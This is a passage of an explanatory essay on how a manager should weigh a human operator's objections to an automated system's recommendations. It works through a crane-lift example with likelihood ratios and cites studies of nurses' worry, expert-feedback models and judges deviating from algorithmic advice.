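With the less informative operator, a veto costs more than ignoring the objections, while a thorough inspection still saves a little. Using an objection to trigger an inspection is therefore safer when the manager is unsure how good the operator is. But an inspector who doesn't know what to look for may miss the fault. If the operator is good and the inspection finds only half the faults, a veto is better.

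According to *When Nurses Worry* (Byrne, Massey and colleagues, 2025), hospitals' early warning tools often include a nurse's worry as a criterion for escalating care when other clinical markers look normal. In the study by Romero-Brufau and colleagues, a clinician came to the bedside in only 43% of the cases in which a nurse's worry rose to the highest level. An organisation that uses this kind of signal to trigger a check has to make sure the check takes place.

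If the manager treats an objection as an input, the same objection can lead to different decisions. If its likelihood ratio is 6 whatever the system's estimate, the objection raises the chance of failure from 0.5% to 3% for a lift the system rates 99.5% likely to succeed, and from 15% to 51% for one it rates 85% likely to succeed. The manager might go ahead with the first lift and postpone the second.

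*To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) shows why giving a model a person's input can work better than choosing between the model's judgement and the person's. In its example, a patient has one of four conditions, which depend on two yes-or-no facts. The machine knows one fact and the doctor knows the other, so each can only narrow the answer to two conditions and is right half the time. Handing the case from one to the other can't raise accuracy above 50%, but a model that receives both facts is always right.

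The learning-to-ask method trains an ordinary model, a second model that also receives the expert's feedback, and a rule for when to ask the expert. If the organisation can ask about only 20% of cases, the best rule is to ask about the 20% in which feedback should reduce the expected loss most.

The researchers tested this on about 4,400 chest X-rays with simulated feedback based on real doctors' annotations. A bare verdict of "healthy" or "not healthy" gave no advantage over handing cases to the doctor. Probabilities for each of four conditions raised accuracy by up to about 5% when the system asked for feedback on 90% of the X-rays. But each probability was the share of doctors, out of at least three, who had reported the condition, while the bare verdict simulated one doctor. Some of the gain may have come from consulting more people.

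An operator who can't give a reason may still be able to say how worried they are. In the study by Romero-Brufau and colleagues, the likelihood ratio for a transfer to intensive care was 18 when nurses' worry was at either of the top two levels and 40 when it was at the highest.

A system can also infer worry from what people do. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* describes CONCERN, which calculates hourly risk scores from how often and when nurses assess a patient. NEJM Journal Watch reports a randomised trial in 74 hospital units with about 60,000 admissions. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% in units that used the system and 0.95% in the others. The trial shows that a system can work when it uses inferred worry as an input, but it didn't compare this design with a simple rule that lets a worried nurse summon help.

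### Should the operator have to give reasons?

Requiring people to explain their objections can reveal bias. According to *Man and machine*, a 2024 study by Stevenson and Doleac found that race predicted when judges departed from an algorithm's sentencing advice, with longer sentences for Black defendants. If judges had to justify each departure, a reviewer could at least see which justifications were weak or inconsistent. But bias can also come from the algorithm. In a child welfare screening study described in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), workers' overall judgement narrowed the gap between Black and white children's rates of investigation from 20% under the algorithm alone to 9%.

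Requiring an explanation can also exclude sound objections. If the manager in the first example acted only on objections that the operator could explain, the manager would catch 15 bad lifts instead of 30. Assuming the inspection finds every fault, the total cost would rise from $640,000 to about $786,000.

One solution is to act on the objection first and ask for reasons afterward. *Piloting a Nurse-Led Critical Care Outreach Service* describes a hospital service that ward nurses could call because of a gut feeling. The visit gave the nurse a chance to put the feeling into words. The crane operator could likewise stop the lift first and talk through the worry during the inspection.

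A manager can also look for bias without asking the operator for reasons. Suppose the operator objects to 20% of the successful lifts prepared by one subcontractor and 5% of those prepared by another, although the system rated them all equally. The operator may be biased against the first subcontractor, or may be noticing careless work that happened not to cause a failure. Either way, the manager knows what to investigate. But when a decision affects someone's liberty or family, that person has a claim to reasons that the owner of a crane load does not, even if unexplained judgements are accurate on average.

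### Operators without a record

A new operator has no record, but the manager can soon learn how often they raise false alarms, because most lifts succeed. The false alarm rate limits how much weight their objections can deserve. An operator who objects to 10% of successful lifts can't have a likelihood ratio above 10, even if they object to every lift that fails. If they object to only 1% of successful lifts, the limit is 100.

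In the meantime, the manager can choose a response that requires little evidence. With the costs above, postponing a lift rated at 95% requires a likelihood ratio of about 3.4, but a thorough inspection requires only about 1.4. The manager can also consider whether the operator has had the regular conditions and clear feedback needed to develop reliable intuition.

The record can become useful fairly quickly. After 400 lifts rated at 95%, about 20 will have failed. If the operator objected to 12 of the failed lifts and 38 of the 380 successful ones, the 95% confidence interval for the likelihood ratio runs from 3.8 to 9.6. Even the lower end is high enough to justify postponing. Postponed lifts have no outcomes to record, but trial lifts a few centimetres off the ground could supply some.

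### Rare disasters

If a collapse occurs once in 10,000 lifts, an objection with a likelihood ratio of 6 raises the probability of a collapse to only 0.06%. Similarly, nurses' worry had a likelihood ratio of 18 but raised the risk of a transfer to intensive care to only 2.6%.

An objection can still matter if the disaster is costly enough. At a probability of 0.06%, spending $3,000 to postpone is worthwhile if a collapse would cost more than $5 million. Above $30 million, postponing is worthwhile even at the baseline risk of 0.01%, so the manager should improve the safety of every lift rather than wait for an objection. Enormous stakes are therefore a poor reason to defer to an objection in particular.

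It is also hard to measure how much weight an objection deserves. Estimating a 60% detection rate to within ten points takes about 92 failures, or 920,000 lifts at one failure per 10,000. A manager can use near misses or simulated faults instead, but the results may not apply to other kinds of fault. An operator who senses a slipping strap may not sense a cracked beam.

### When the objections stop

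An operator may object less often because the system has improved, or because they have stopped looking for problems. Suppose the system still fails 5% of the time, but the operator now objects to only 20% of the bad lifts and 1% of the good ones. Each objection is now more informative, with a likelihood ratio of 20, and raises the chance of failure to 51%. But the operator now misses 40 of every 50 failures, up from 20. A lift without an objection fails 4.1% of the time, up from 2.3%, so a manager who relies on the old record will underestimate the risk when the operator doesn't object.

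People may also stop objecting without changing their minds. Albright, of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30% to 40%. The results are consistent with the idea that judges had less to lose from a mistake because the recommendation reduced their liability. A crane operator may likewise see less personal risk in going along with a 95% estimate than in stopping a lift that would have succeeded.

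The manager can't tell these explanations apart by counting objections, but the operator's detection rate can help. If the system has improved, there will be fewer failures, but the operator should still object to about the same share of them, unless they have become harder to spot. If the operator used to object to 12 of every 20 failures and now objects to only 4 of every 20, complacency or reluctance is more likely. To find out which, the manager can hide the system's estimate for a random sample of lifts and ask the operator to privately rate their worry before each one. If the operator still gives the bad lifts higher ratings, they can still sense the danger but have become unwilling to speak up.
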